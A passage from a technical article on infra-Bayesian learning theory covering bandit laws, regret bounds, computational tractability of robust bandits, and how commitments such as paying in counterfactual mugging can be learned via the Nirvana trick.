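where r is the average reward. The two sides are equal because what the adversary does under A has no effect on the reward under B. On the right-hand side there is only one minimum, over a single set of distributions, each of which is an equal mixture of a distribution from A and one from B. The agent is making one worst-case choice against that set. It is as if a fair coin had settled the law before the first round, and Murphy could then do anything the law allowed but could not change the coin.

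Aryal and colleagues call this a classical mixture. They contrast it with a Knightian mixture, in which the agent pools the distributions from all its hypotheses without weights and judges each policy by the worst of them. Pooling A and B this way gives the maximin ranking, in which the lazy and testing policies tied.

The agent uses the weights only once, to compare whole policies before the first round, and then follows the best policy. It would have trouble revising the weights by Bayes' rule. Suppose it plays arm 2 once and the arm pays. That outcome had a probability between 0.3 and 0.9 under A and between 0.4 and 0.5 under B, so the new weight on A could be anything from 0.3/(0.3 + 0.5) = 0.375 to 0.9/(0.9 + 0.4) ≈ 0.69. The agent doesn't have to choose a number in this range. If it wants updated beliefs, it can apply the infra-Bayesian update to the set of mixtures, and it will still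 want to follow its plan.

### Why bandit laws are learnable

The testing policy works because A and B disagree clearly about arm 1. Matolcsi outlines a policy that works for every bandit law. In most rounds, the agent plays the arm with the best average reward so far. Occasionally it explores by trying the other arms, less and less often but without ever stopping. For example, it could explore in rounds 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, taking the arms in turn. It would then spend 100 of the first 10,000 rounds exploring, and 1,000 of the first million.

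Murphy knows the policy and may try to mislead the agent early on, but can only do so by first giving it more reward than arm 1 guarantees. Under A, Murphy could let arm 2 give a reward 90 per cent of the time for its first 1,000 pulls, then reduce this to 30 per cent. The agent would prefer arm 2 until that arm's average fell below arm 1's, which is at least about 0.6. This would take no more than about another 1,000 pulls, since (900 + 300)/2,000 = 0.6. By then the agent would have received at least 0.6 per round from arm 2, as much as arm 1 would have guaranteed.

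The general proof uses the same idea. Let a be the arm with the best guarantee under the true law, and v the amount it guarantees. Whatever Murphy does, each pull of a has an expected reward of at least v, given everything that has happened so far. Because the agent keeps returning to a as it explores, the law of large numbers implies that the average reward from a will almost certainly stay above v − ε from some round onwards, for any ε > 0.

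From then on, whenever the agent is not exploring, it plays an arm whose average is at least v − ε. Up to the last time it chooses a particular arm this way, it has earned at least v − ε per pull from that arm, and all its later pulls of the arm are exploratory. The exploratory rounds and the early rounds before the average from arm a settled down make up a shrinking share of the total. The agent's overall average is therefore, in the limit, at least v − ε. Since ε can be arbitrarily small, the regret tends to zero. The policy does not use the true law, so the same policy learns every bandit law.

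The proof assumes a finite number of arms and gives no rate. Kosoy notes that hypotheses that only bound the expected reward, as A and B do, often have poor regret bounds, so a learnable class may still be slow to learn.

An agent with this policy can also prepare for an adversary that switches between laws A and B. It can add a law C, under which arm 1 pays with probability 0.1 to 0.8 and arm 2 with probability 0.3 to 0.9, which covers anything the adversary could do by switching. The testing policy does badly under C, because the adversary could let arm 1 pay well for 200 rounds and then pay only 10 per cent of the time. An agent following the exploring policy would notice the change and still secure 0.3 per round in the long run.

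If A is true then so is C, because C allows everything that A allows. Appel and Kosoy point out that more than one law can be true, and that an agent with low regret under every law earns at least about as much as the best guarantee of any true law. So if A holds, the agent averages at least about 0.6, even though it also considered C. The agent in Aryal and colleagues' bandit experiment in effect considered only a law like C. If it had also considered some more specific laws, it could have started to learn without giving up its long-run guarantee.

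### Laws with hidden states

Under a bandit law, the agent's past actions never change which distributions the law allows. Matolcsi describes a more general kind of law in which they can. The world has a state that the agent can't see directly. The current state and the agent's action determine a credal set over the next state. Murphy picks a distribution from this set, and the agent receives an observation that depends on the new state. A bandit law is a special case where the state records only the latest observation.

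This form is very general. *Crisp Supra-Decision Processes*, part of a series of introductory posts on infra-Bayesianism, includes a proof that these partially observed laws are equivalent to causal laws, the laws one can build from a set of ordinary environments.

According to Matolcsi, Kosoy has proved that a class of partially observed laws is learnable if every law in it has finitely many states and is communicating. A law is communicating if, for any two states, the agent has a policy that takes it from one to the other with probability 1, whatever Murphy does within the law.

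For example, suppose pulling arm 1 sometimes jams both arms until the agent pulls a reset lever. The agent loses a few rounds to jams while it explores, but it can always unjam the arms, so these losses matter less and less as the horizon grows. Without the lever, the jam would be a trap and the theorem would not apply.

### Policies that are optimal for a prior over laws

The exploring policy is a specific procedure for bandit laws. An agent can instead give every law L in its class a prior weight ζ(L) and choose the policy with the highest weighted guarantee,

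Σ ζ(L) W(π, L).

Infra-Bayesian writers call such a policy infra-Bayes-optimal. Matolcsi shows that if a class of laws is countable and learnable, and every law in it has positive weight, then the infra-Bayes-optimal policies for successive horizons learn the class. An agent that chooses its whole policy in advance by this standard will therefore learn under these conditions without being told to explore.

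To see why, note that an agent's guarantee under a law equals V(L) minus its regret. No policy can change V(L), so the policy with the highest weighted guarantee also has the lowest weighted regret. Because the class is learnable, some family of policies has regret that tends to zero under each law. Its weighted regret also tends to zero. This holds even for an infinite class, because average regret never exceeds 1 and all but finitely many laws share as small a total weight as one likes. The infra-Bayes-optimal policies have weighted regret at least as low, so theirs must tend to zero as well. Finally, regret is never negative, so under any single law L,

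Reg(π, L) ≤ (weighted regret of π)/ζ(L).

The right-hand side tends to zero because ζ(L) is fixed and positive.

In the example with two arms and 10,000 rounds, the testing policy has an average regret of about 0.006 under B and almost none under A. With equal weights, its weighted regret is about 0.003. The infra-Bayes-optimal policy does at least as well by this measure, so its regret under either law is at most about 0.003/0.5 = 0.006.

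A countable class of laws is learnable if every finite subset of it is learnable. The agent can list the laws in order and use a policy that learns the first few, including more of them as the horizon grows. It must add laws slowly enough that its regret under those already included keeps falling.

An infra-Bayes-optimal policy also exists for many classes that are not learnable, but its regret may not vanish under every law. Even for learnable classes, the optimal policy is usually too hard to compute.

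### Does the prior bring back precise probabilities?

Some readers of the infra-Bayesian literature find the prior over laws odd because the agent assigns no probability to arm 2 giving a reward under law A, but assigns A a probability of exactly one half. If the agent uses laws because it can't list the true environment, it is unclear what could justify a precise probability for each law.

Kosoy has replied that the theory can work without the prior. She and Appel prove regret bounds that hold for every law in a class and use no prior weights. But such a uniform bound is usually possible only if the laws are not too complex. In a class that includes ever more complex laws, some will take much longer to learn than others. Kosoy regards the weights as a way to allow larger regret for these harder laws.

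The regret under a single law is at most the weighted regret divided by that law's weight. If the weighted regret is 0.003, a law with a weight of one half has regret of at most 0.006. For a law with a weight of 1 in 1,000, the limit is 3, which is no use because average regret can't exceed 1. The limit becomes useful only at a longer horizon, when the weighted regret has fallen below 0.001. On this reading, a small weight means that the agent accepts slower learning under that law, not necessarily that it thinks the law is unlikely.

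Kosoy also suggests that the agent could set the weights by starting with very detailed hypotheses, favoring simpler ones, and then replacing each with a looser law that is easier to compute. *Crisp Supra-Decision Processes* describes one way to do this by merging many detailed states into one and leaving their differences to the adversary. Even if the world doesn't exactly match any of the detailed hypotheses, it may still obey one of the looser laws.

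Instead of a single prior, an agent can use a credal set of priors and judge each policy by its highest weighted regret over that set. If the set contains every prior, this is the largest regret under any law. Suppose the set allows any weight on A from 0.3 to 0.7. Over a long horizon, the lazy policy would have a weighted regret of up to 0.14 and playing either arm forever would have up to 0.21, while the testing policy's regret would still tend to zero.

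In a comment on LessWrong, Pathak proposed using a credal set over environments instead of laws. The agent would keep its expected regret low for every prior in the set. Pathak later accepted the objection that this does not help when the true environment is missing from the agent's list of environments. With two arms, the agent would have to list every way the adversary might vary the payments, which it can avoid by using a law.

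Independent work also supports combining precise weights with imprecise laws. Epstein and Seo (2015), in *Exchangeable capacities, parameters and incomplete theories*, consider an endless row of urns, each holding 100 red and blue balls. Suppose somebody puts the same group of balls in every urn and fills the remaining places in a way the agent doesn't understand. If the common group has 60 balls and half are red, the chance of drawing red from any urn lies between 0.3 and 0.7. The agent can hope to learn this range, but not how the other 40 balls vary from urn to urn.

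Epstein and Seo start with an agent whose preferences fit a standard model of aversion to unknown odds, and add two axioms: the agent doesn't care which urn a bet is on, and its preferences satisfy a weakened form of the independence axiom from expected utility theory. They prove that such an agent ranks bets as if it had exactly one probability distribution over the possible ranges for the odds, while leaving the odds within each range open. The agent's preferences between bets determine the weights in that distribution. However, the theorem only covers bets on draws the agent can't influence, and a critic of precise priors could reject the weakened independence axiom.

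The choice of weights makes little difference over a long horizon. If A has weight w, the testing policy is worth about 0.4 + 0.2w, always pulling arm 1 is worth about 0.1 + 0.5w, and always pulling arm 2 is worth about 0.4 − 0.1w. The testing policy therefore beats arm 1 by 0.3(1 − w) and arm 2 by 0.3w, so it is the best of the three for any w strictly between 0 and 1.

Over a short horizon, the weights act much more like ordinary probabilities. Compared with playing arm 2 throughout, the 200-round test gains about 0.3 per round if A is true and loses up to 60 in total if B is true. With equal weights, the test is worth running if the agent has more than about 200 rounds. If A has a weight of 1 in 1,000, the agent needs about 200,000 rounds.

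## What regret bounds guarantee and what they cost to compute

Even if a class of laws is learnable, an agent may not have enough time to learn it. A regret bound limits how much reward the agent can lose over a given number of rounds. Researchers usually state the bound for total regret over T rounds, which is T times the average regret per round, and leave out constant factors and powers of log T.

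Two rates come up repeatedly, T^(2/3) and √T. Over 1,000,000 rounds, the first gives a total regret of 10,000, or 0.01 per round, and the second gives 1,000, or 0.001 per round. An agent with T^(2/3) regret needs a billion rounds to bring its average down to 0.001.

In general, no agent can guarantee regret that grows more slowly than √T, even without an adversary. After n pulls of an arm, the estimate of its average reward is typically off by about 1/√n. If two arms differ by 1/√T, then T rounds are too few to tell them apart reliably, and an agent that settles on the worse one loses about T × 1/√T = √T. For K ordinary arms with rewards between −1 and 1, Kosoy quotes a lower bound of √(KT)/10, which is about 141 for two arms and a million rounds. The standard optimistic method has a guarantee of 8√(KT ln T) + 3K, or about 42,000. The two bounds are far apart here even though they grow at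 nearly the same rate, so the rate alone is a poor guide to an agent's regret over a particular horizon.

Kosoy proved a regret bound of order √T for a large class of laws. For each arm, a law allows exactly the distributions that satisfy certain linear equations, and the agent has to learn the coefficients. In the traffic-light example, an equation could fix the average total number of trips for each setting of the lights and leave the split between beach and cinema to Murphy. The bound does not depend on the number of arms, which can be infinite.

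The regret bound depends on the geometry of the law. Suppose the possible average outcomes form a disc of radius 1, and the law confines them to a straight line. If the line passes 0.5 from the centre, Murphy can move 0.866 along it in either direction. An error of 0.01 in the line's position can reduce this to about 0.860. If the line passes 0.99 from the centre, Murphy can move only 0.141, and the same error can reduce this to zero. When a law allows only outcomes near the edge of what is possible, an agent must estimate the law very precisely to know the worst case.

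### Why the target is a worst-case value

Most research on learning against an adversary uses a more demanding target, the reward that the best fixed policy would have earned against the adversary's actual actions. Appel and Kosoy avoid this target because of a theorem in *Online Learning in Unknown Markov Games* (Tian, Wang and colleagues, 2020). In the theorem's setting, an agent plays K episodes of H steps each, and an opponent whose actions the agent cannot see influences the rewards and the next state. Every algorithm then has worst-case regret of at least order min(√(2^H K), K) against the best policy in hindsight.

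The proof uses a kind of combination lock. The combination is a string of H bits that stays the same in every episode. At each step, the agent moves to one of two states, and the opponent randomly chooses anew in each episode which of the two is on the right path. The agent therefore can't tell from the state whether its last choice was correct. It gets the high reward only at the end, and only if every choice was right, so it can do little better than try combinations one by one. There are about a million combinations with 20 steps and about a trillion with 40.

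In hindsight, the best policy is the one that enters the right combination. But the opponent could also have changed the combination every time, and then no policy would have earned much more than guessing does. The worst-case value is therefore about what guessing earns, so an agent that guesses has almost no regret against it. The agent could try to do better by holding a separate law for each of the 2^H combinations, but it would again need an enormous number of episodes to tell them apart.

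### Regret against laws the data cannot tell apart

Appel and Kosoy also study how quickly an agent can learn an arbitrary class of laws. They adapt the decision-estimation coefficient, which Dylan Foster and colleagues developed for hypotheses that each specify a single distribution. In any round, a good agent should either earn close to its target or learn enough to rule out some laws. The coefficient is the least regret per round that the agent must accept against laws it cannot yet distinguish from its current estimate.

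Let M be the estimate, which gives a distribution of outcomes for every action, and let f(a) be the expected reward of action a under M. The agent draws its action from a distribution p. In its simplest form, the coefficient is

min over p of max over L of V(L) − E\_{a∼p}[f(a)],

where V(L) is again the best guarantee under law L. The maximum covers only the laws for which E\_{a∼p}[D²(M(a) → L(a))] ≤ ε². In words, these are the laws that lie close to the estimate on the actions the agent actually takes.

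The arrow marks a one-sided distance. For two credal sets Ψ and Φ,

D(Ψ → Φ) = max over μ in Ψ of min over ν in Φ of D(μ, ν),

which is zero whenever Ψ lies inside Φ. Suppose the agent estimates that an arm pays with probability 0.5, and a law allows anything from 0.4 to 0.6. Taking D as the difference in probability for simplicity, the distance from the estimate to the law is zero, because the law allows 0.5. The distance from the law to the estimate is 0.1. Only the first matters, since an arm that pays half the time gives the agent no evidence against the looser law. With a symmetric distance, the agent might discard that law although it could be true.

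The two bandit laws from before show how the coefficient works. Under law A, arm 1 gives a reward with probability 0.6 to 0.8 and arm 2 with probability 0.3 to 0.9, so the best guarantee is 0.6. Under law B, the ranges are 0.1 to 0.3 for arm 1 and 0.4 to 0.5 for arm 2, so the best guarantee is 0.4. Suppose the agent currently estimates 0.3 for arm 1 and 0.4 for arm 2, which fits B. If it plays only arm 2, its data fit A equally well, and its regret against A is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2.

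If the agent plays arm 1 with probability q, the average squared distance from its estimate to A is q × 0.3² = 0.09q. With ε = 0.03, law A is excluded as soon as q exceeds 0.01. The agent then has regret only against B, equal to 0.1q, or about 0.001. A few pulls of the worse-looking arm therefore add little regret and avoid a regret of 0.2.

This version gives no protection against a law just beyond the cutoff, so Appel and Kosoy use a "fuzzy" coefficient, in which a law at twice the permitted squared distance still counts for half. In the example, the agent must balance the loss from playing arm 1, 0.1q, against its discounted regret under A, about 0.2 × 0.0009/(0.09q). It does best playing arm 1 about 14 per cent of the time, which gives a coefficient of about 0.028. For other small values of ε, the coefficient is about 0.94ε.

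Total regret is at most about 2T times the coefficient, plus terms for estimation errors. When the agent can estimate well, the appropriate ε shrinks roughly as 1/√T. A coefficient proportional to ε, as in the example, then gives regret of order √T. If the coefficient shrinks only as the square root of ε, the bound is T^(3/4), and if it shrinks as the cube root, the bound is T^(5/6). The corresponding lower bounds are weaker, at √T for the square root and T^(3/4) for the cube root. They still imply that if the coefficient shrinks more slowly than every power of ε, no algorithm can achieve a rate T^p with p below 1.

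The agent gets its estimates from a simulated prediction market. Each law has a bettor that bets against the market whenever the odds conflict with that law. The algorithm sets the odds so that the bettors' total wealth never changes. If the odds kept conflicting with a true law, its bettor would eventually own more than this total, which is impossible. With N laws, the total squared error over all rounds is therefore at most ln(2N/δ) with probability at least 1 − δ. For 1,000 laws and δ = 0.001, this is about 14.5, however many rounds the agent plays.

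An estimate can be consistent with a true law and still be too high. Suppose the law guarantees a reward of at least 0.7 from an arm, the arm yields 0.8, and the market predicts 0.9. The prediction is consistent with the law, but the agent will keep receiving less reward than it expects. To limit this error too, Appel and Kosoy add a pessimistic bettor that profits whenever rewards fall short of the market's prediction.

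### Faster learning at a higher computational price

Appel and Kosoy apply their theory to robust reinforcement learning, in which Murphy chooses the reward and the next state from a credal set at every step. For T episodes of H steps, with S states and A actions, they prove a regret bound of order H√(S³AT). Tian and colleagues had earlier proved a bound of order H²(SAT²)^(1/3). One factor of H in their bound comes from the larger rewards they allow.

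The new bound is better over many episodes but grows faster with the number of states. After adjusting for the difference in rewards, and ignoring constants and logarithms, it is smaller only when T exceeds S⁷A, which is 40 million episodes with ten states and four actions.

Tian and colleagues have an efficient algorithm, which keeps a running estimate of the value of each state and adjusts it after each visit, but Appel and Kosoy state that theirs is not computationally efficient. Their algorithm treats the agent's policy for an entire episode as one action, and with ten states, four actions and five steps there are 4⁵⁰ (about 10³⁰) deterministic policies. Appel and Kosoy left open whether a polynomial-time algorithm could reach √T.

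*Near-Optimal √K-Regret for Online Learning in Uninformed Markov Games* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, November 2026) reaches the same rate for a related problem, also without an efficient algorithm. The regret over K episodes is of order H^(3/2)S√(AK), where S now counts the states at all steps together. The target comes from *Online Learning for Uninformed Markov Games* (2026) and is the worst case among only the policies the opponent actually used. This is a stricter standard than the ordinary worst-case value, because if the opponent never changes its policy, the agent has to approach the best response to that policy.

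Liu and colleagues' result does not replace Appel and Kosoy's, because the adversaries differ. Appel and Kosoy let Murphy respond to the action the agent has just taken, which lowers what any policy can guarantee, just as letting Murphy see the coin toss did in Ellsberg's problem. In Liu and colleagues' setting, the opponent may know the agent's policy but must act without seeing the result of the agent's random choices.

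The algorithm works with a list of up to (HK + 1)^S candidate tables of future losses. With S = 10 states spread over H = 5 steps, and K = 1,000,000 episodes, this limit is about 10⁶⁷. An agent that could run the algorithm would learn from few episodes but need an impossible amount of memory.

### Why a polynomial-time learner needs a rate

An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of its input size. Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, ask for a learner that runs in time polynomial in T and in the size of the problem's description. They also require its total regret to be at most T^(1−α) times a polynomial in that size, for some fixed α above zero.

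Without the second requirement, almost any slow learner would qualify. An agent can postpone a long computation until it has so much data that the computation is short by comparison. Suppose a learner has total regret of √n after n choices but needs 2^n steps of computation to make them. Over a million rounds, the agent could have the learner make only 20 choices, which takes 2²⁰, or about a million, steps. The agent would play each choice for 50,000 rounds, and the learner would treat the average outcome of those rounds as one observation.

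The running time is now roughly proportional to T, and average regret still tends to zero. But after a million rounds, average regret is still about 1/√20, or 0.22. Halving it would take 80 choices, and so about 2⁸⁰ rounds (more than 10²⁴). An agent that delays its computation this way is formally both efficient and able to learn, but it learns far too slowly to be useful.

### A growing ellipsoid

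Kosoy and Pathak find an efficient learner for a special case of the linear laws. An arm is a point x in a ball, an outcome is a point y in another ball, and the reward is a known linear function of both. The true law is a set of equations

Cy + Bx + d = 0

that the expected outcome must satisfy. The agent knows neither the matrices B and C nor the vector d. Murphy can choose any distribution whose mean satisfies the equations, and can change it every round. The equations must also stay clear of the grazing case.

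The agent combines each arm and outcome into one vector, (1, x, y). Under the true law, the expected value of this vector always lies in a particular subspace. Without noise, every observation outside the part of the subspace the agent already knew would reveal a new direction. Because single outcomes are noisy, the agent keeps an ellipsoid, which starts as a small ball around the origin and stretches as evidence comes in. The agent may never learn directions that Murphy never uses, but those directions have no effect on its reward.

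Kosoy and Pathak first describe a simpler learner, which plays one arm throughout each block of n rounds. Before each block, it works out which outcomes of each arm lie within the ellipsoid. If an arm has no such outcomes, the learner plays that arm to learn about it. Otherwise, it optimistically ignores outcomes outside the ellipsoid, pessimistically scores each arm by its lowest reward over the outcomes inside, and plays the arm with the highest score.

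After each block, the agent checks whether the average outcome lies inside the ellipsoid. If it does, the reward was at least as high as the arm's score, which is at most about 1/√n below the best guarantee, so the block's total regret is at most about √n. If the average lies outside, the block's regret may be as large as a constant times n, but the agent stretches the ellipsoid to include the new point. Each stretch increases the ellipsoid's volume by at least a constant factor, so this can happen only about log n times.

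With T/n blocks, total regret is of order n log n + T/√n. The best block length is about T^(2/3), which gives regret of the same order. A million rounds are then split into 100 blocks of 10,000. Ignoring constants, an uninformative block adds about 100 to the regret, and an informative one adds up to 10,000.

This learner wastes time when an arm is plainly worse than expected, because it finishes the block anyway. In the faster version, the agent considers every outcome in the ball but adds a penalty to the reward of those far from the centre of the ellipsoid, so that they count for less in the worst case. It recalculates the average after each round and ends the block once the penalty, multiplied by the number of rounds in the block, passes a threshold. A block can last only a few rounds if the discrepancy is large, or thousands if it is small. There are about log T blocks. Each block adds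 a fixed regret of about √T, and each round adds about 1/√T more, so total regret is of order √T, up to logarithmic factors.

No learner can improve on that rate here, because ordinary linear bandits are a special case and require √T regret. Kosoy and Pathak say that they proved the slower bound mostly themselves and that GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, used their notes to improve it to √T.

To run in polynomial time, the agent must also find the best arm efficiently, which means solving a maximum over arms of a minimum over outcomes. Kosoy and Pathak convert the inner minimum into a maximum, which leaves a single maximization problem with a quadratic objective and six quadratic constraints, or nine for the simpler learner. The number of constraints does not grow with the dimensions of the balls, so they can use a polynomial-time method by Daniel Bienstock. The method finds only approximate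 solutions, but the errors are small enough to preserve the regret rate.

The constants in the regret bound are large. Suppose the arms and outcomes are both two-dimensional, the law is as far from grazing as the theory can represent, and the reward changes by at most 1 for each unit of distance between outcomes. At a million rounds, the explicit bound is about 260 per round, which guarantees nothing because it is far more than the agent could lose. It falls below 0.1 per round only after about 200 trillion rounds. The learner may do much better in practice, since proofs like this one often overestimate regret.

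### Where the computation becomes hard

Kosoy and Pathak show that slightly more general versions of the problem are NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check in polynomial time. One such version replaces the ball of outcomes with a simplex, the higher-dimensional version of a triangle. This is a natural case because the possible probabilities for a finite list of outcomes form a simplex.

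If the arms form a simplex and the outcomes still form a ball, the problem stays easy, because the agent needs to consider only the simplex's corners and can treat them as a finite list of arms. The problem becomes NP-hard if the arms form a general polytope, a shape with flat faces. It also becomes hard if the arms and outcomes both form balls but the equations include products of the arm, the outcome and the unknown coefficients.

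Finding the arm with the best guarantee is NP-hard even for an agent that knows the true law, so an agent that wants to commit to that arm faces this problem before it has anything to learn. Kosoy and Pathak also give an example in which an agent can easily find the best arm once it knows the law, but learning is still computationally hard, so access to a perfect planner doesn't always make learning tractable.

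If a problem is NP-hard, no polynomial-time algorithm solves every case of it unless P = NP, meaning that every problem whose solutions can be checked in polynomial time can also be solved in polynomial time. NP-hardness does not show that every case is hard, or that the hard ones take exponential time. The generalised problems might have algorithms that are slower than polynomial but much faster than exponential.

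### What an agent can do without incurring regret

Even an agent that has enough compute may behave oddly while satisfying its regret bound. In *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism*, Matolcsi describes an agent that incurs a loss of 10 when it observes a 1 and no loss when it observes a 0. Taking action Y adds a loss of 1, and taking action X adds none. The agent's actions don't affect what it observes, so Y is always worse than X.

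Now suppose the agent's policy is to take Y while the observations alternate 0, 1, 0, 1, and to switch permanently to X when the pattern breaks. This policy has vanishing regret under every bandit law. Murphy has to show a 0 half the time to keep the pattern going, so the agent's average loss is 5 + 1 = 6 per round. If Murphy can show a 1 every time, the loss is 10 per round, so Murphy has no reason to exploit the policy's flaw by keeping the pattern going. If the law limits the probability of a 1 to 0.99, the pattern has less than a 1 in 20,000 chance of lasting 2,000 rounds.

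But the real environment isn't adversarial, and it may simply alternate. The agent then wastes 1 per round for as long as it runs. The only bandit law consistent with strict alternation allows every distribution, and the best guarantee under that law is a loss of at most 10. The agent loses only 6, so it has no regret.

The agent can remove this flaw by adding a law under which every second observation is 0. It could then guarantee a loss of 5 by always taking X, so a loss of 6 would count as regret. The law doesn't have to describe the environment perfectly. Matolcsi considers the square-free sequence, which has a 1 at every position not divisible by a square number greater than 1. No law with finitely many states captures this sequence exactly, but a simpler law can require a 0 at every position divisible by 4 or 9 and leave the rest to Murphy. Under this law, always taking X limits the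 agent's loss to about 6.67 per round. If the agent took Y whenever it saw the square-free sequence, Murphy could produce that sequence and raise the loss to about 6.08 + 1 = 7.08. A policy with low regret under the simpler law therefore cannot have this flaw, whereas a classical learner whose environments all have finitely many states could.

Choosing the best policy for a prior over laws doesn't always help. Matolcsi imagines observations that spell out, in Morse code, a promise of a large reward if the agent keeps taking Y until a certain time. The promise turns out to be false, and a new one follows. If the prior gives enough weight to laws under which such promises are true, and very little to other laws that could explain the messages, the agent may keep taking Y for a substantial share of its life. He thinks a prior that favours simple laws might prevent this, but has no proof.

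Matolcsi's best-known example is a hot stove. An agent has learned that touching the stove burns its hand, and it expects the worst from everything it can't explain. Then the rain stops and it finds a coin. These events are worth more to the agent than avoiding a burn, so Murphy would not have arranged them to trick it into touching the stove. None of the agent's laws explains its good luck, and its regret bound no longer rules out touching the stove. Matolcsi admits the story is somewhat unfair, because the problem disappears if some law accounts for most of the good luck.

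One could add laws that limit the agent's average loss from unrelated events, but the averaging period is hard to choose. An environment with longer and longer runs of good and bad luck will eventually violate any limit set for a fixed number of rounds. A limit over the agent's whole life would make the law depend on the horizon, which can prevent learning. For example, the agent would have to spend half its life being burned to test a law under which a stove burns it for the first half of its life and then produces gold.

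In the comments on Matolcsi's post, Kosoy first replied that the agent touches the stove to explore, and compared it to early chemists, who must have looked foolish to other people. Matolcsi answered that this agent had already explored, and that a change in the weather should not undo what it learned. Kosoy agreed that the regret bound does not rule out this behavior, but argued that natural algorithms would behave better. An upper-confidence algorithm, like the optimistic method for ordinary bandits, picks a hypothesis that is plausible given the evidence and follows a policy that is optimal under it. It would not touch the stove unless some plausible hypothesis made that worthwhile.

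Kosoy and Pathak's learner supports this reply, at least for bandits. It chooses arms by their scores and does not track how far ahead of its target it is, so a run of good luck does not by itself make it careless. However, this property comes from the algorithm's design, and another learner could satisfy the same regret bound without having it.

Kosoy's reply also assumes that the agent follows a sensible policy among those that are optimal under its hypothesis. Under total ignorance, for instance, a policy that wastes a little reward only after good luck is as good in the worst case as one that wastes none, because Murphy can prevent good luck. Kosoy suggested requiring the agent to approach a policy that is still optimal when a little noise makes every observation possible. This would exclude the wasteful policy if total ignorance were the only true law.

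Kosoy later withdrew the proposal because two laws can be true at once, one more specific than the other, and there may be no policy that is optimal under both. Under the more specific law, the apparently wasteful action might bring the good luck. Kosoy tentatively concluded that an agent with a rich enough set of laws may have to touch the stove occasionally, since it can never be certain that doing so has no benefit.

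## Which commitments can be learned from experience

The laws in the last two sections specify what may happen after each action, but predictors do not fit this form. In counterfactual mugging, the payment on heads depends on what the agent would have done on tails, and nothing in the heads branch records that. An agent can learn to pay only if it has a hypothesis that makes paying worthwhile and describes the predictor without referring to the agent's policy.

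### Turning a predictor into a credal set

The infra-Bayesian solution is to let Murphy choose the prediction. For counterfactual mugging, the credal set includes an environment where the predictor has written down "pay" and gives $100 on heads, and one where it has written down "refuse" and gives nothing. In both, the predictor asks for $10 on tails. Under the hypothesis, an agent that ever acts against the written prediction receives an unlimited reward. Kosoy and Appel call this imaginary outcome Nirvana, and the construction is known as the Nirvana trick.

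| Policy | Expected reward if the prediction is "pay" | Expected reward if the prediction is "refuse" | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | $45 | Unlimited | $45 |
| Refuse | Unlimited | $0 | $0 |

Murphy never picks a prediction that the agent might falsify, because the agent would then expect an unlimited reward. That leaves only the correct prediction, so the agent pays, as an updateless agent would. Without the unlimited reward, Murphy would always write "refuse". Paying would then be worth −$5 and refusing $0, so the agent would refuse.

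A large finite reward would sometimes be enough. With a fair coin, a prize of $100 for exposing a false prediction keeps the worst-case value of paying at $45. But if the coin landed tails only once in a thousand tosses, the agent could rarely expose a false prediction, and the prize would have to be almost $100,000 to preserve the full value of paying. An unlimited reward works however rare the test is, as long as the test has some chance of happening.

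Kosoy said in her AXRP interview (Filan, 2021) that the agent can safely believe in this infinite reward. A good predictor never makes the mistake that would trigger it, so no observation will contradict the belief. She and Appel later found a version without the infinite reward, in which the credal set is empty after a false prediction. The minimum over an empty set counts as infinite, so the agent makes the same choices, but the hypothesis is now only that a false prediction is impossible.

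For a single problem, it is fair to object that the modeller builds in the answer by adding a case only so that the agent will ignore it. The advantage is that every environment in the set takes actions and returns observations, like any other hypothesis in reinforcement learning, so an agent can consider the hypothesis alongside alternatives and drop it if the data count against it.

Aryal and colleagues took a more direct route and gave their agent a model that depends on the policy. They used Newcomb's problem, in which the agent can take an opaque box alone or take it together with a transparent box that always holds $1. The opaque box holds $10 if a predictor expected the agent to take it alone, and is otherwise empty. The agent chooses a probability p of taking one box, and a predictor with accuracy α reads p and predicts one-boxing with probability p(2α − 1) + (1 − α). The agent's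 expected reward is then

11 − 10α + p(20α − 11),

so it should always take one box if α is above 0.55 and always take both if α is below 0.55. In simulations averaged over 1,000 episodes, the agent did so. Aryal and colleagues report that the same method finds the best policy in other problems with predictors, including some where the agent has to randomise.

However, they gave the agent the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy at the start, so it had nothing to learn. The result confirms that an agent which compares whole policies chooses well once it knows how the predictor works, but leaves open how an agent could learn this.

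### Predictions that never face a test

The Nirvana trick fails when a false prediction has no chance of being exposed. Filan's example is the transparent Newcomb problem, where the agent sees into both boxes before choosing. Box A holds $1,000. Box B holds $1,000,000 if the predictor expects the agent to take only B when it sees that B is full. Otherwise, B is empty.

With a perfect predictor, an agent that takes only B if B is full, and both boxes if B is empty, always finds B full and earns $1,000,000. But Murphy can falsely predict that this agent would take both boxes on seeing B full, and so leave B empty. The agent then takes both boxes and gets $1,000. Because it never sees B full, it never disproves the prediction. Its worst case is $1,000, the same as for an agent that always takes both boxes, so maximin ranks the two policies equally.

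Kosoy and Appel call a hypothesis pseudocausal if what happens never depends on what the agent would do in situations that have zero probability. More precisely, if the hypothesis allows a distribution over histories under policy π, it must also allow that distribution under any policy π′ that acts the same way as π throughout every history to which the distribution gives positive probability.

The transparent Newcomb problem is not pseudocausal. Let π be the policy of always taking both boxes, and π′ the policy of taking only box B when it is full and both boxes when it is empty. Under π, the agent finds B empty and takes both boxes. An agent following π′ would do the same on seeing B empty, so a pseudocausal hypothesis must allow this history under π′ too. But a perfect predictor would never show an empty box to an agent that follows π′. Counterfactual mugging is pseudocausal because the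 coin lands tails half the time whatever the predictor wrote down.

The problem disappears if the predictor fills B only when it expects that the agent, on seeing B empty, would take it and leave the $1,000 behind. An agent that plans to do this will find B full, because if Murphy left B empty, the agent would falsify the prediction, so Murphy can never make it take the empty box. An infra-Bayesian agent can commit to accept a loss in a bad situation if doing so keeps that situation from arising. It has trouble when it must give something up in a good situation to make that situation possible, unless the situation has some chance of arising anyway.

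A little noise gives the agent that chance. Suppose the noise fills B 1 per cent of the time, regardless of the prediction. If Murphy falsely predicts that the agent would take both boxes, the agent now has a 1 per cent chance of seeing B full and exposing the error, which is enough to rule out the prediction. Taking only B when it is full is then worth $1,000,000 in the worst case, while always taking both is worth 0.99 × 1,000 + 0.01 × 1,001,000 = $11,000.

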